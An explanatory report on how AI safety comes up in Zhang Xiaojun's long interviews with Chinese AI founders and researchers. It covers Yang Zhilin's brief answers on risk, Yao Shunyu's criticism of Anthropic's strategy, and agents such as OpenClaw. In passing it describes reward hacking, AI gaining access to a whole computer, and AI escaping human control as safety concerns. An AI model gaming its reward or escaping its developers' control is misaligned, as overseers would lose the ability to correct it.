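# AI safety and risk in Zhang Xiaojun's interviews with Chinese AI founders

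## Who is Zhang Xiaojun, and what do her interviews record?

Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺) is a Chinese business journalist known for very long interviews with founders, researchers and investors in China's technology industry. She wrote interviews for "Periscope" (潜望), a Tencent News column. Since April 2022 she has also hosted a podcast, 张小珺Jùn｜商业访谈录, roughly "Zhang Xiaojun's Business Interviews". Her guests include the heads of companies that build large AI models. Some of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

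Her interviews are therefore a source on what Chinese founders think about AI safety, though she does not specialise in the subject. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by escaping human control. A company's technical papers describe how its models work and rarely mention the founder's worries, which may come up in an interview of several hours. But these are business interviews, and anyone looking for remarks about danger must search through hours of talk about money, staff and engineering.

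### The podcast and its guests

Zhang released her first episode on 29 April 2022. By 21 October 2026 the feed held 161, according to Pod Engine's directory entry, *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*. Her own numbering had reached 155 by then, so it leaves out a few items. The directory labels the show weekly, but it has averaged about one episode every ten days. The gaps vary, with six weeks between episodes 153 and 154 and six days between 154 and 155.

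In the show's description, Zhang promises conversations of two to seven hours, dense with information from the frontier. She presents herself as a financial journalist who covers AI, the technology giants, venture capital and well-known people, and she claims thirteen journalism awards, including prizes from the Society of Publishers in Asia each year from 2022 to 2024. Her own studio, 语言即世界 ("Language Is World"), produces the show. The conversations usually last at least two hours, but her December 2025 interview with Zheng Qingsheng of the investment firm Sequoia Capital China lasted 103 minutes, by the timing in StationLM's *126. 和红杉郑庆生聊* (2025).

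The guests most relevant to this report run AI model companies. In 2024, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan each looked back with Zhang on a year of building their company. Many other founders on the show run other kinds of companies. In October 2026, she spoke with Qian Cheng of Ecovacs, which makes household robots, about how a son takes over his father's company. A week earlier, she spoke for three hours with Lindon Gao, founder of the robotics company Dyna, about the disagreements in robotics, with digressions on Marcus Aurelius and the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming.

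Zhang also interviews researchers and engineers, some of whom are founders. StationLM's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, another directory page, lists a three-hour interview from July 2026 with You Kaichao, who works on vLLM, open-source software for running language models efficiently. They discussed how the software manages memory, how a volunteer project governs itself, the choice between an academic and an engineering career, and how a company of this kind raises money.

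Zhang also interviews investors and strategists, who give a wider view. Li Guangmi, who heads the investment firm Shixiang, returns regularly to review large models. In the December 2025 edition, Li forecast an "AI War" between two alliances, one around OpenAI and one around Google. Zeng Ming, a business strategy scholar and former Alibaba executive, predicted in September 2026 that probably neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would be the big winner of the AI era.

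Zhang usually asks how a company raised its money, whom it hired and lost, which technical approach it bet on and why, how the founder organises the work, and how the founder lives. Discussing the technical bet can lead to safety, since a founder who expects AGI within a few years may have thought about what happens afterwards. Guests have much less reason to mention safety when discussing fundraising or succession.

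### From conversation to text

Zhang's second interview with He Xiaopeng, chairman and chief executive of the carmaker XPeng, in 2026 is an example of the record she leaves for later readers. The aggregator traeai carries an English version of her notes on its page *143. 对何小鹏的第二次访谈*. The notes consist of a short introduction, an outline with eight timed headings for 88 minutes of talk, a list of platforms, a credit to partners and a disclaimer that the episode is not investment advice. Topics in the outline include how a chief executive uses AI for small surveys, XPeng's large bet of 2025, its humanoid robot Iron and a new car model. The audio is on Xiaoyuzhou, a Chinese podcast app, as well as on Apple Podcasts and Spotify, and the video is on Bilibili and other sites. Zhang directs those who prefer reading to her studio's WeChat account.

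A recording preserves the order of the conversation, the hesitations and the moment at which a guest changes the subject. In a written interview, an editor cuts, tidies and often rearranges the conversation. For example, Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese outlet that writes about technology companies for investors, interviewed Yang Zhilin around the start of 2024, close to the time of Zhang's own interview with him. Overseas Unicorn published the two-hour conversation in numbered parts arranged by theme, with one of Yang's best lines as a heading and an introduction that praises him as a founder who truly "understands" large models. Readers can learn from this text what Yang was willing to publish, but not how long he paused before an answer or what the editor left out.

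There is only scattered evidence about the audience. Pod Engine lists 17 ratings on Apple's American store and 33 on Spotify, but most of Zhang's listeners presumably use Chinese apps. The He Xiaopeng episode had 2,116 plays on Xiaoyuzhou two hours after its release. The first comments came from people who follow the industry closely. One listener cited a time stamp and objected that He still thought of AI coding tools as help for junior programmers, which the listener considered a generation out of date. Another compared He's manner with that of Li Xiang, a rival carmaker.

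Readers abroad come to the interviews for the founders' reasoning in their own words. Chinese founders explain their strategy mostly in Chinese, to Chinese interviewers and audiences, so foreign analysts often depend on translations. In January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent spoke at a summit in Beijing. A Chinese technology account released a transcript, and *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, brought the discussion to English-language readers. Zhang's interview with Yang has also been translated into English. The translation appears with the Overseas Unicorn interview on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, a forum whose members have long argued about the dangers of advanced AI.

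### Four meanings of "safety"

Readers from that forum and readers from the technology business may understand the word "safety" in an interview differently. The word has four relevant meanings, and a guest can care a great deal about one while having no opinion on the others.

| Meaning | What a guest might be discussing | Chinese words that signal it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or catastrophe | Whether people could still shut down a system more capable than they are | 失控 (out of control) |
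| Alignment as a training technique | How to get enough good examples to teach a model to follow instructions | 对齐 (alignment) |
| Misuse and security | Whether a criminal could write malware with a chatbot, or a thief copy a company's model | 滥用 (abuse), 网络安全 (cybersecurity) |
| Social harm | Which office jobs will disappear, or whether a few companies will hold too much power | 失业 (unemployment), 垄断 (monopoly) |

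The word "alignment" causes the most confusion because it has a broad sense and a narrow one. Broadly, aligning a model means making it do what people intend, and researchers who fear a loss of control regard a powerful system with the wrong aims as a central danger. In the Chinese AI industry, the word often refers only to a stage of training. A developer first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of text, called pre-training, and then aligns it by training it further to follow instructions and answer helpfully. Yang used the word in this narrow sense with Overseas Unicorn, explaining that models need one type of data for pre-training and another for alignment, and that the alignment data is "much more expensive to acquire". Yang hoped that AI-generated data would reduce the cost by several orders of magnitude. Yang was discussing production costs, so counting this as a remark about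 danger would inflate any tally.

Another exchange in the same interview is harder to classify. The interviewer brought up the American AI company Anthropic and its emphasis on explainability, the attempt to understand why a model produces a given output. Anthropic does this work partly for safety, since developers who understand a model's internal workings have a better chance of catching hidden faults. Yang treated the question as one about users' trust in a product. Yang said that nobody needs an explanation if a model almost never makes things up, and that explanation "may also just be part of alignment". The exchange could be classified as being about safety because of the question, or about product quality because of the answer. The answer seems the better guide to what Yang had in mind, though the question shows that the interviewer knew of the Western debate.

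The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking specialists keep apart. Safety usually concerns harm that a system causes, and security concerns attacks on it or through it. Chinese speakers rely on the words around 安全 to show which they mean, as in 食品安全 (food safety) and 网络安全 (cybersecurity). But a translator has to choose between "AI safety" and "AI security" for 人工智能安全, the standard phrase for the field. If the founder of a car company told Zhang "我们很重视安全" ("we take 安全 very seriously"), they would probably be talking about crashes. From the founder of a chatbot company, the same words could refer to leaks of customer data, output that Chinese regulators forbid, or a model that escapes control.

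A transcript search for 安全 therefore picks up mentions of seat belts and of 安全感, the feeling of personal security that a founder may lack when money runs short. It also misses a guest who talks for ten minutes about machines taking over but says only 失控 (loss of control) or 风险 (risk), so someone has to read the passages to judge whether they are about AI safety.

### Limits of the record

For most episodes, readers need good Chinese or must rely on a translation they can't check. Zhang's interview with Yang is a rare case of a full English translation, and even that has flaws. In the accompanying Overseas Unicorn interview, the translator left in two slightly different versions of one sentence about model architecture. Machine translation is riskier, since a serious error could turn a warning about AI into a reassurance. He Xiaopeng had once told Zhang that making cars was like swimming in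 a sea of blood, and the last heading of their second interview repeats the image: 没有一家游出血海 ("not one company has swum out of the sea of blood"). The English version on traeai is "No one has bled out in the sea", which suggests nearly the opposite.

Pod Engine offers transcripts of 101 of the 161 episodes, but only paying customers can read them in full. For the other 60, a researcher has to find Zhang's own text version, if there is one, or listen to the episode.

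The guests are also a selected group, since people who agree to spend hours with a journalist tend to like talking and have something to promote. Founders of young AI companies need investors, and they know that investors are listening. When Overseas Unicorn asked Yang whether a model company should tell a story about AGI or about a hugely popular app, Yang began by saying, "How to tell a story depends on the mindset of the investors." It is hard to say whether this makes founders talk about danger more or less. A founder may avoid the subject because it frightens investors and attracts regulators, or may bring it up because a dangerous technology sounds powerful. Heads of listed companies have further reasons to be careful. In her notes to the episode with He, Zhang tells listeners that the guest has some concerns and secrets that must wait. She also credits Weibo and Sina Finance, two Chinese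 media platforms, as co-presenters.

Show notes are the easiest part of the record to consult, but they are the weakest evidence of what a guest did not discuss. In the He episode, the heading "The bet placed in 2025" covers almost 23 minutes of conversation. A long exchange about whether humanoid robots could hurt people could take place in that time without appearing in the outline. Another heading, "The incident last year", covers about eight minutes. The incident may have been an injury, a failed demonstration or a quarrel in the press, and only the recording or the text can show whether those minutes are relevant to safety. A heading that mentions risk is good evidence that the subject came up. Most of Zhang's episodes with other founders have no such heading, so someone would have to listen to them to find out whether risk was discussed.

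## What did Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI tell her about AI risk?

Yang Zhilin, born in 1992, studied at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company had about 80 employees when Zhang interviewed him for "Periscope" early in 2024, and in May 2026 it reportedly raised $2 billion at a $20 billion valuation, according to Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026).

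The interview appeared on 29 February 2024. Most of it is about OpenAI's video generator Sora, shown two weeks earlier; the gap between Chinese models and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model; and the funding round Moonshot was in the middle of. Zhang asked about danger from AI three times, always near the end, and Yang never brought it up himself. Zhang describes the text as a full transcript with some edits for readability, so Yang's answers on risk were probably just as brief when he gave them.

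### Hinton, the "AI empire" and the worst outcome

Zhang raised the subject after asking Yang about Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who doubts that language models can learn true knowledge of the real world. Yang agreed with her that LeCun was exaggerating the models' limitations. She then asked about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google in 2023 and has since warned that AI could escape human control. Yang replied that Hinton's concern indicated "great confidence in the growth of technological capacity", and called him the opposite of LeCun.

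Yang treated Hinton's warning as a forecast of how capable AI will become, and did not address its second premise, that people may be unable to control systems more capable than themselves. His focus on capability is reasonable, since few people worry about losing control of a machine they expect to stay weak. It is also respectful, as he could easily have called Hinton an alarmist.

Yang plainly accepted the premise about capability. Two questions later, Zhang asked how likely it was that the scaling law, the pattern that models improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters, would ultimately fail. He answered, "About 0." Some other reason must have kept him from sharing Hinton's alarm, perhaps a belief that engineers can make very capable systems safe, but he did not give one.

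The investor Lu Qi had said that OpenAI would outgrow Google, and Yang agreed that the most successful AGI company would be bigger than any company at the time. This led to Zhang's most direct question about AI risk. She asked Yang to suppose he ended up running this "AI empire": "what would you do to protect humanity?" In the English translation, Yang replied that "thinking about this now is lacking some preconditions". He added that Moonshot was willing to cooperate with others in society and to improve, "including having more safety measures in our models".

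This answer contains the largest concessions of the three. Yang accepted that a model company has some responsibility for safety, that it should work with outsiders, and that its models would benefit from more protection than they had. He did not say which measures he meant, who should decide on them, or whether he would ever hold a model back. He also did not discuss the power that the head of such a company would have, although the word "empire" made the subject relevant.

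Yang said the question was premature, which is understandable from the head of an 80-person company that was still trying to catch up with GPT-4. But his answer fits badly with his prediction, earlier in the interview, of "some degree of AGI" within three years. That would leave little time to work out how to protect humanity.

Near the end of the interview, Zhang asked Yang what he would least like to see if AGI continued to develop. He named nothing, saying that he was rather optimistic and that AGI could "help human civilization develop to the next stage". Just before this, he had told her that what he most wanted to know about the industry was the upper limit of AGI, and what kind of company and products it would lead to. He expressed this uncertainty as curiosity and showed no sign of worry.

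That optimism is weak evidence of what Yang thinks about AI risk in particular, because founders who are raising money tend to talk this way about everything. Three questions earlier, Zhang had asked what he feared most about starting a company. There was plenty to fear, but he answered in much the same spirit, saying that he feared not much and that you just have to charge ahead.

The record on risk is thin partly because Zhang did not follow up on any of the three answers. After Yang's answer about Hinton, she asked how to stop models from making things up. After the "AI empire" answer, she asked about his goals for 2024, and after the answer on the worst outcome, she asked whether anyone had called him too much of a techno-idealist. She was more persistent when Yang mentioned the night he worked out that he needed to raise $100 million, asking where and how he had done the sums and, a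 little later, how late he had stayed up.

### Counting the exchanges

The interview is short enough that its exchanges can be counted by hand. An exchange is one turn by Zhang and Yang's reply, and it is about risk if its subject is harm from AI, control of AI or protection against it.

Zhang speaks 111 times in the interview, mostly to ask questions. Three of these exchanges (2.7%) are about risk, and they come near the end, as the 97th, 101st and 108th. Searching the English translation for the interviewer's label finds only 110 turns, because it prints one of her questions, about whether China and the United States will differ, under Yang's name.

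Some of Zhang's questions are only arguably about AI risk. Her question about what Yang would least like to see might not count, since it does not mention danger. Her question about "hallucination", the tendency of models to state false things with confidence, might count, though Yang treated it as a technical fault that scaling would cure. When she asked whether to invest in applications or in models, Zhang also quoted the investor Zhu Xiaohu's claim that a model trained for two or three months could "immediately replace humans", which touches on jobs.

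| What counts as an exchange on risk | Exchanges | Share of 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Only Hinton and protecting humanity | 2 | 1.8% |
| Also what Yang would least like to see | 3 | 2.7% |
| Also hallucination | 4 | 3.6% |
| Also the remark about replacing humans | 5 | 4.5% |

The share stays below 5% under any of these rules. Yang's three answers on risk are also short, totaling 73 words in English, fewer than he used in a single answer about the changing price of GPUs, the chips companies use to train their models.

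A word search would have given a worse result, because five of the eight uses of "safe" and "safety" in the English text (counting Zhang's introduction and the headings) are about business. One is Zhang's remark in the introduction that Moonshot did not pursue "safe" products for corporate customers. The other four are in the phrase "safe landing", which here means finding a product that earns money before investors lose patience. The phrase probably translates 落地 (literally "to touch the ground"), the ordinary Chinese business term for putting a technology to practical use. The section heading "I'm not at all anxious about making a safe landing" could look alarming in search results, but it is about revenue.

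A search for either word finds five exchanges. Three are about commercial success, and the search misses the question about the worst outcome.

Yang's remark about preventing an explosion most naturally refers to the failure of his venture, though someone who found it through a keyword search could mistake it for a worry about a dangerous machine. When Zhang asked whether he had been anxious in the past year, he compared the work to building a rocket and said the team discussed every day what fuel would make it go faster and "how to prevent it from exploding". Later, when Zhang asked what Moonshot had achieved so far, he said it had built a prototype, worked out part of the fuel recipe and begun to see a market for its product. The rocket stands for the company and its technology.

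Yang also warned that a much stronger general model could make a small software company's product pointless. He called this a "dimensionality collapse attack", a phrase from a science fiction novel by Liu Cixin in which a weapon flattens the solar system into two dimensions.

### Predictions that passed without a question about control

Yang's statements that bear most on risk came much earlier, in answers about technology. Zhang asked what Moonshot would do after teaching its models to handle very long texts. Yang said the next two milestones were building a single model that handles text, images and video together and enabling AI "to continuously improve without human data input". He expected both within two to three years, possibly sooner.

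At the time, most language models learned from text people had written, and companies were beginning to run short of it. Yang's solution was for models to produce their own training material. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Yang had gone further that month, telling Overseas Unicorn that sufficiently advanced models would improve themselves completely and so pass the limits of human ability.

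People who worry about loss of control pay close attention to this kind of development because a model that learns mainly from its own attempts can become more capable than the people who supervise it, and they may find it harder to tell what it has learned. But a model that needs no human data can still depend on people, since its developers choose the tasks, decide what counts as success and can stop the training. Yang didn't say how much of this control he expected people to keep.

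Zhang did not ask Yang about AI risk. She remarked that the world would look completely different in three years and invited him to imagine it. Yang said that AI would be able to do many of the things people do today, perhaps better, "but the key is how we use it". This was the closest he came to raising risk unprompted, and it was an obvious opening for a question about it. Zhang went on to ask about Moonshot's next step and whether it would put everything into catching up with GPT-4.

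### From closed to open models

Zhang also asked about open-source models, as Google had just released one called Gemma. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Yang said that open models were behind closed ones and seemed unlikely to catch up. He argued that anyone could contribute to older open-source software, but improving a large model takes expensive computing power, so talent and money gather in closed companies. He thought it would "most likely" be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to give it away. He expected that laggards might do so, or that companies might release small models to disrupt the market, since these were worth nothing anyway.

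All of these reasons are commercial. Neither Yang nor Zhang mentioned any of the consequences for safety. Once a model is open, its developer cannot withdraw it and users can train away its refusal to help with crimes, but outside researchers can also study it closely.

In July 2025, Moonshot released its new flagship, K2, as an open model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes two versions, one ready for use in chat and one for researchers and builders who want "full control for fine-tuning", meaning further training on their own examples. K2 had a trillion parameters, and Tech Buzz China calls it the first Chinese open-source model of that size. A year later, the company released the weights of Kimi K3. CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, calls K3 the largest open-weight model in the world so far. It also says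 that many in the industry once expected almost all advanced AI models to be closed, as Yang did in 2024.

Moonshot's practice changed, but Yang may have kept more of his old reasoning than it seems. He had said that the leader would be foolish to open its model and that companies behind the leader might well do it. In 2025, Moonshot was competing with richer American companies whose best models were closed, and an open model was a way to win users and attention. If that was the motive, the decision is weak evidence of how dangerous Yang thought such models were, and Moonshot might close its models again if it ever took a clear lead.

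### The second conversation, in 2025

Zhang interviewed Yang again in 2025, after the release of K2. The evidence for what he said about risk is second-hand. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, a newsletter article for startup founders, summarises a 90-minute interview that is very probably this one. The article doesn't name the interviewer, but the conversation it describes covers K2 and *The Beginning of Infinity*, a book by the physicist David Deutsch, and includes the image of an unknown snow-capped mountain that Yang had used with Zhang a year earlier.

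The article quotes a rough translation, which renders the name of Anthropic's model Claude as "Cloud" and apparently "scaling law" as "scaling load". The writer picks out ten lessons for founders rather than following the conversation from start to finish. The article therefore shows that danger from AI came up, but it can't support a count like the one for 2024.

Near the end, it was again the interviewer who raised the subject, this time by asking about the destruction of human civilisation. "I don't think so," Yang said, but he added that "you can't say that there is no risk" and that people could do a lot about it. If the translation is right, he admitted the risk more plainly than he had in 2024, when he never explicitly said that AI was risky. The AI Corner does not report what he thought people could do. It sums up his position as "survivable risk", but that phrase is the writer's.

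By the same account, Yang called AI a magnifier for human civilisation. He said a person needs twenty or thirty years to master a field, and that AI could shorten that time and speed up scientific discovery. He divided the meaning of human life into creation, experience and love, and expected AI to eventually take over most creative work but not experience or love. He expected the economic transition to last years and said society would have to find new ways for people to earn a share of the value. He said much more about social harm here than in 2024, but little of it concerned control.

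His view of AGI had also changed. In 2024, he had predicted "some degree of AGI" within three years. Now he described AGI as a direction, not something reached "suddenly" overnight. He compared it with the steam engine, whose economic effects took a century to work through. A gradual arrival would be reassuring, because people would have time to notice and correct problems. However, Yang also pointed out that models already beat 99% of people in mathematics and programming contests. A system could become dangerous through one ability that strong, such as breaking into computers, long before anyone agreed to call it AGI.

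Deutsch's book may explain some of his calm. Yang took two lines from it that he thought people should carve in stone, that problems are inevitable and that problems can be solved. On this view, societies stood still before the scientific revolution and have progressed since then by solving problems, with each solution producing new ones. Yang said he hoped the snow mountain had no end. Someone who thinks like this can admit that AI is risky and still see no reason to stop, because the risk is one more problem to solve. According to The AI Corner, though, Yang applied the idea to the limits of reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, so the link to his answer about civilisation is an inference.

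In 2025, Yang acknowledged that good human-made data was running out and said that more computing power was going into reinforcement learning, where a model learns from samples it generates itself. So part of what he had predicted in 2024 was becoming routine. The article presents it only as a gain in efficiency.

Yang did discuss one classic alignment problem, reward hacking, but as a problem of managing staff. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, and safety researchers worry that a capable system could do a great deal of damage that way. Yang said that if a company gives people targets instead of instructions, they may "hack" the targets, and that he had not yet worked out how much freedom to give his own team.

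## How often does safety come up with her other guests, and what do they say?

There is usable evidence for seven of Zhang's guests besides Yang: a complete transcript for one, part of a machine transcript for another, and only notes, summaries or topic lists for the other five. The complete transcript is of an interview with Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇), who is not a founder but a researcher at Google DeepMind in Silicon Valley. He talked about AI risk at some length and proposed a way to control powerful AI.

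Sozai's *Yao Shunyu* is a transcript that uses AI-generated English subtitles. StationLM has a garbled machine transcript of a conversation with the investor Li Guangmi and lists topics for two other guests. traeai's *对罗福莉3.5小时访谈* (2026) gives the title of Zhang's interview with Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on large models. JEPAwiki's *Saining Xie Interview* has notes on a seven-hour conversation, probably also Zhang's, since few other interviewers talk for that long.

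| Guest | Date | Evidence | Did AI risk come up? | Meaning of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Kaichao, vLLM | 28 July 2026 | Topic list | Not among the topics | None known |
| He Xiaopeng, XPeng | Between April and July 2026 | Show notes | Unknown; the outline includes a robot and an unexplained "incident" | None known |
| Luo Fuli, Xiaomi | 24 April 2026 | Title and summaries | Possibly, in connection with jobs | Social harm |
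| Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇), Google DeepMind | Early 2026 (recording) | Full transcript | Yes; Zhang and Yao each raised it | All four |
| Li Guangmi, Shixiang | 24 December 2025 | Partial transcript and topic list | Not among the topics | None known |
| Zheng Qingsheng, Sequoia Capital China | 21 December 2025 | Topic list and quotations | Not among the topics | None known |
| Xie Saining, AMI Labs | 2025, according to JEPAwiki | Notes | Unknown | None known |

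The gaps in the table prove little. Sozai prints fifteen summary points above its transcript of Yao's interview, and none mentions safety. The episode's opening clips leave it out too.

Zhang has also interviewed another Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. She has apparently interviewed Ji Yichao of Manus, which makes AI agents, as well. Recordings of these interviews would show whether either guest talked about risk.

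### Anthropic's plan and the nuclear comparison

Yao trained as a theoretical physicist, then spent about a year at Anthropic helping make its Claude models better at programming. He joined Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2025. Zhang's interview with him lasts nearly three hours and fifty minutes, and less than three minutes of it are about Anthropic's safety strategy. Yao seems to have raised the subject himself, but only the context shows who is talking, because Sozai gives every line the same speaker label.

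He had been explaining why individual people and companies no longer matter much to AI progress. He said the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, might have taken many more years to invent without Google's research group. But now that everyone knows how to train large models, he thought no organisation could stop the technology. If Anthropic stopped developing AI, for example, its rivals would carry on and Anthropic's voice would "only get smaller".

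Yao said that Anthropic, despite its concern about safety, trains some of the most powerful models because it believes it needs the best model for others to listen to its safety proposals. He called this "very naive". He expected many developers to have excellent models, which would leave none able to dictate to the others. He said a company that writes rules for AI can govern only itself.

Yao wanted a self-enforcing mechanism and gave nuclear weapons as an example. Several countries can destroy one another, and this balance of power keeps them stable. He thought stopping AI "from doing bad things" might ultimately require something similar.

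Yao's criticism of Anthropic is more convincing than his alternative. He said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped worrying about whether they could catch up with one another, and a company with such a small lead can't force its rivals to do much. Yao did not consider that it could still influence them in other ways, such as by showing that a safety measure is affordable or by giving governments evidence.

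The nuclear comparison works best when one country deliberately uses AI against another. Deterrence depends on an opponent who can be identified and fears retaliation. If a model escaped its developer's control, there might be no such opponent. Nuclear weapons also require scarce materials, and treaties and inspections have helped keep the number of nuclear states small. Yao expected good models to spread widely, which would make a stable balance harder to maintain.

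His claim that nobody can stop AI is also most plausible for a company acting alone. Governments acting together would have more power, especially over the chip supply. Yao himself told Zhang that a shortage of computing power put Chinese developers at a significant disadvantage.

The idea that AI is unstoppable came up repeatedly in the interview. Yao compared AI to a wave and researchers to surfers, and said that every project he had worked on would have happened without him. This is modest and may be true of most projects, but if every capable researcher thinks this way, none of them has much reason to refuse dangerous work. Yao did name responsibility as one of the most important traits in a researcher, by which he meant working carefully and putting the company's whole system ahead of one's own results.

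Yao had left Anthropic partly because he disagreed with what he called the "anti-China stance" of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He put this at about 40% of his reasons, though he told Zhang not to take the figure too seriously. He also disliked some changes in the company's culture and wanted to learn about work Anthropic did not do, such as generating images and video. He did not say that he left over safety. Still, as a Chinese researcher who already objected to Amodei's views on China, he may have been less attracted to a plan in which an American company leads and everyone else listens.

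Amodei had recently accused three companies of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. Yao called distillation "an open secret". He thought copying a rival's answers wholesale was unethical in business and rather foolish, because it showed that a company did not know what it wanted to build. He was more interested in a subtler method, using other companies' models to help prepare or evaluate a developer's own training data, which he considered a commercial grey area. When Zhang asked which companies used each method, he named some on condition that she bleep them out. Distillation is a security question as well as a business one, but neither asked whether a copied model would keep the original's safeguards.

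Yao complained about infighting at OpenAI and about it having too few people who get things done, but he said nothing about its safety policy. He mentioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, only as a technical leader who seemed to have lost the ability to make decisions.

According to an AI-generated summary of Luo Fuli's interview that lzwjava published in *AI's Self-Evolution Threatens Work*, she also said that Anthropic's technical path was correct and that the industry now agreed. The summary connects her view to a shift from chatbots to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software and other tools. Her praise therefore seems to be for Anthropic's engineering, and it doesn't show what she thinks of the company's warnings.

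### Agents with access to everything

OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets language models do long tasks on a computer, became popular early in 2026. Zhang asked Yao why outsiders had built it rather than Silicon Valley researchers. He answered that a large company takes on a great deal of responsibility when it releases a product. It cannot tell its customers to buy a second computer because the agent might gain access to everything on the first one and crash it. Google "would never release a product like this", he said, without spending a long time improving it and checking for legal and brand risks. The author of an open-source project can publish messy code and invite others to fix it.

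Yao raised this security risk unprompted, to explain why large companies are slow. His explanation also implies that the least careful version of a new kind of agent may reach the public first, because the people with the least to lose can release it soonest. Yao did not draw that conclusion, and Zhang moved on to Yao's expectations for 2026.

Luo seems to have been much more enthusiastic. *Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed*, which very probably summarizes her interview with Zhang, describes how she discovered OpenClaw during the 2026 Lunar New Year. She talked to it from two until six in the morning and spent $1,000 on the first day. She then redesigned its memory and tried it with weaker models, which performed far better than she had expected. Her team used it in group chats on Mac Minis.

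The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks* reports that she also set her team of about 100 a target of at least 100 rounds of dialogue with it per person per day. According to the summary, she did not enforce this. The Mac Minis may have been the second computer Yao had in mind, since a separate machine limits what an agent can damage, or they may just have been convenient. The summary gives no reason for them, so it would be unfair to conclude from her enthusiasm that she took no precautions.

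Yao also thought that within six to twelve months, AI might complete a whole research project, from writing the code and running the experiment to analysing the results, finding its own mistakes and proposing the next hypothesis. Models could already do some of this and were speeding up their own development, but they could not yet connect all the steps.

Yao was working on this himself. One of his two main projects at Google DeepMind was to complete the chain, and the other was to let models work on much longer tasks. He conservatively estimated that AI already wrote 90% of his code. He could test ideas 20 or even 50 times faster than 12 to 18 months earlier.

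Zhang next asked Yao what he had expected of Anthropic's future when he left the company. Yao had just told her that nobody could stop AI, so it would have been natural to ask who would supervise AI that ran its own research. She had also moved on from a similar forecast by Yang without asking about it.

A hiring test that Yao designed suggests how he might have answered. Candidates have 24 hours to complete a reinforcement learning project, and they may use AI for all of it. Yao then questions them for an hour, which usually reveals who handed everything over without understanding what the AI did. He clearly thinks people should understand the work they delegate. But his test takes an expert an hour per project, which would be hard to keep up if agents completed hundreds of projects a day.

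### Alignment and the black box

Yao used "alignment" to mean a training technique. He told Zhang that in one kind of training, developers treat a set of answers as an expert's work and "align" the model with them. He did not discuss whether a model trained this way might pursue aims its developers never intended.

Yao did describe a difficulty that safety researchers would recognise. He said that developers now find it harder to define the behaviour they want than to teach it, and that when the definition is vague, models turn out differently for reasons nobody would have imagined. In his example, which was harmless, early language models wrote code surprisingly well, perhaps because the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, was of higher quality than most web pages. A harmful tendency could also enter a model through its data without anyone planning it, but Yao, who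 was explaining why competing products feel different to users, did not mention this.

Yao also warned that people can easily "hack" any system of evaluation. He was thinking of researchers who choose measurements that make their own work look good. Yang's 2025 remarks about reward hacking were also about hacking by people.

Zhang asked whether science could explain the "black box" of AI. Yao replied that everything, including physics, is a black box to some degree. He admitted that researchers could not trace a practical language model's behaviour to particular artificial neurons, and said that Anthropic's interpretability team could do such work only in small, simple networks. But he objected to the claim that people understand nothing, pointing to the scaling law. He compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which physicists discovered before they knew what heat was.

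The comparison supports Yao's point that a field can advance without a full explanation. It is less reassuring about safety, because the scaling law predicts how well a model will predict text, not whether it will deceive its users or ignore an instruction to stop. Yao treated the lack of understanding as a normal stage in a young science and did not suggest that developers should wait until they know more.

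### Jobs and the concentration of power

Yao sounded most worried when he talked about jobs. Zhang asked when AI would completely replace programmers, and they discussed this for about three and a half minutes, longer than they spent on Anthropic's safety strategy. He expected the replacement to happen gradually and said some companies had already begun laying people off. He called AI "a very centralized technology" that would strengthen a small number of people and cause most others to lose their unique value.

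In his example, one programmer in a thousand would do the work of all the others and earn a hundred times today's salary. He soon added that the number was figurative. Taken literally, the example would cut programmers' total pay by nine-tenths, and he did not say who would receive that money. It might go to AI companies, to the businesses that employ programmers, or to customers through lower prices.

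Zhang asked what advice he had for programmers. He suggested that they embrace new things, become technically strong, learn how their work fits into a large organisation and get better at planning. But he added that AI might acquire the remaining skills over the next year or so. When she told him not to be so pessimistic, he called himself "a famous pessimist". His advice could help someone compete for one of the remaining jobs, but it wouldn't help the other 999 programmers in his example. In 2025, Yang had at least raised the question of how people would share in the gains.

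Yao included himself among the people AI might replace. He said, laughing, that his colleagues at Google and people he knew at Anthropic thought less about whether progress would stall than about what they would do after AI replaced them. Meanwhile, AI had made his working days longer, because he could always try one more idea. He usually started around nine in the morning and, when his family was away, stayed at the office until ten or eleven at night.

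The conversation with Li Guangmi in December 2025 was about power among companies. In the part StationLM transcribes, a speaker who is probably Li predicts that an anti-Google camp will form if Google grows stronger, and an anti-OpenAI camp if OpenAI does. This resembles Yao's balance of power, but the purpose is commercial. Rivals that stop one company from dominating the market may still race one another to release unsafe products.

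The transcript also contains the phrase "AI is a new weapon", but the machine transcription is too poor to interpret it as a warning or anything else, and the next sentence is about people losing money. In one of the few clear passages, an unidentified speaker says in Chinese that a major purpose of the podcast is to encourage Chinese technology companies to buy more AI chips, so this speaker wanted Chinese AI to advance faster.

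### Guests from Western laboratories

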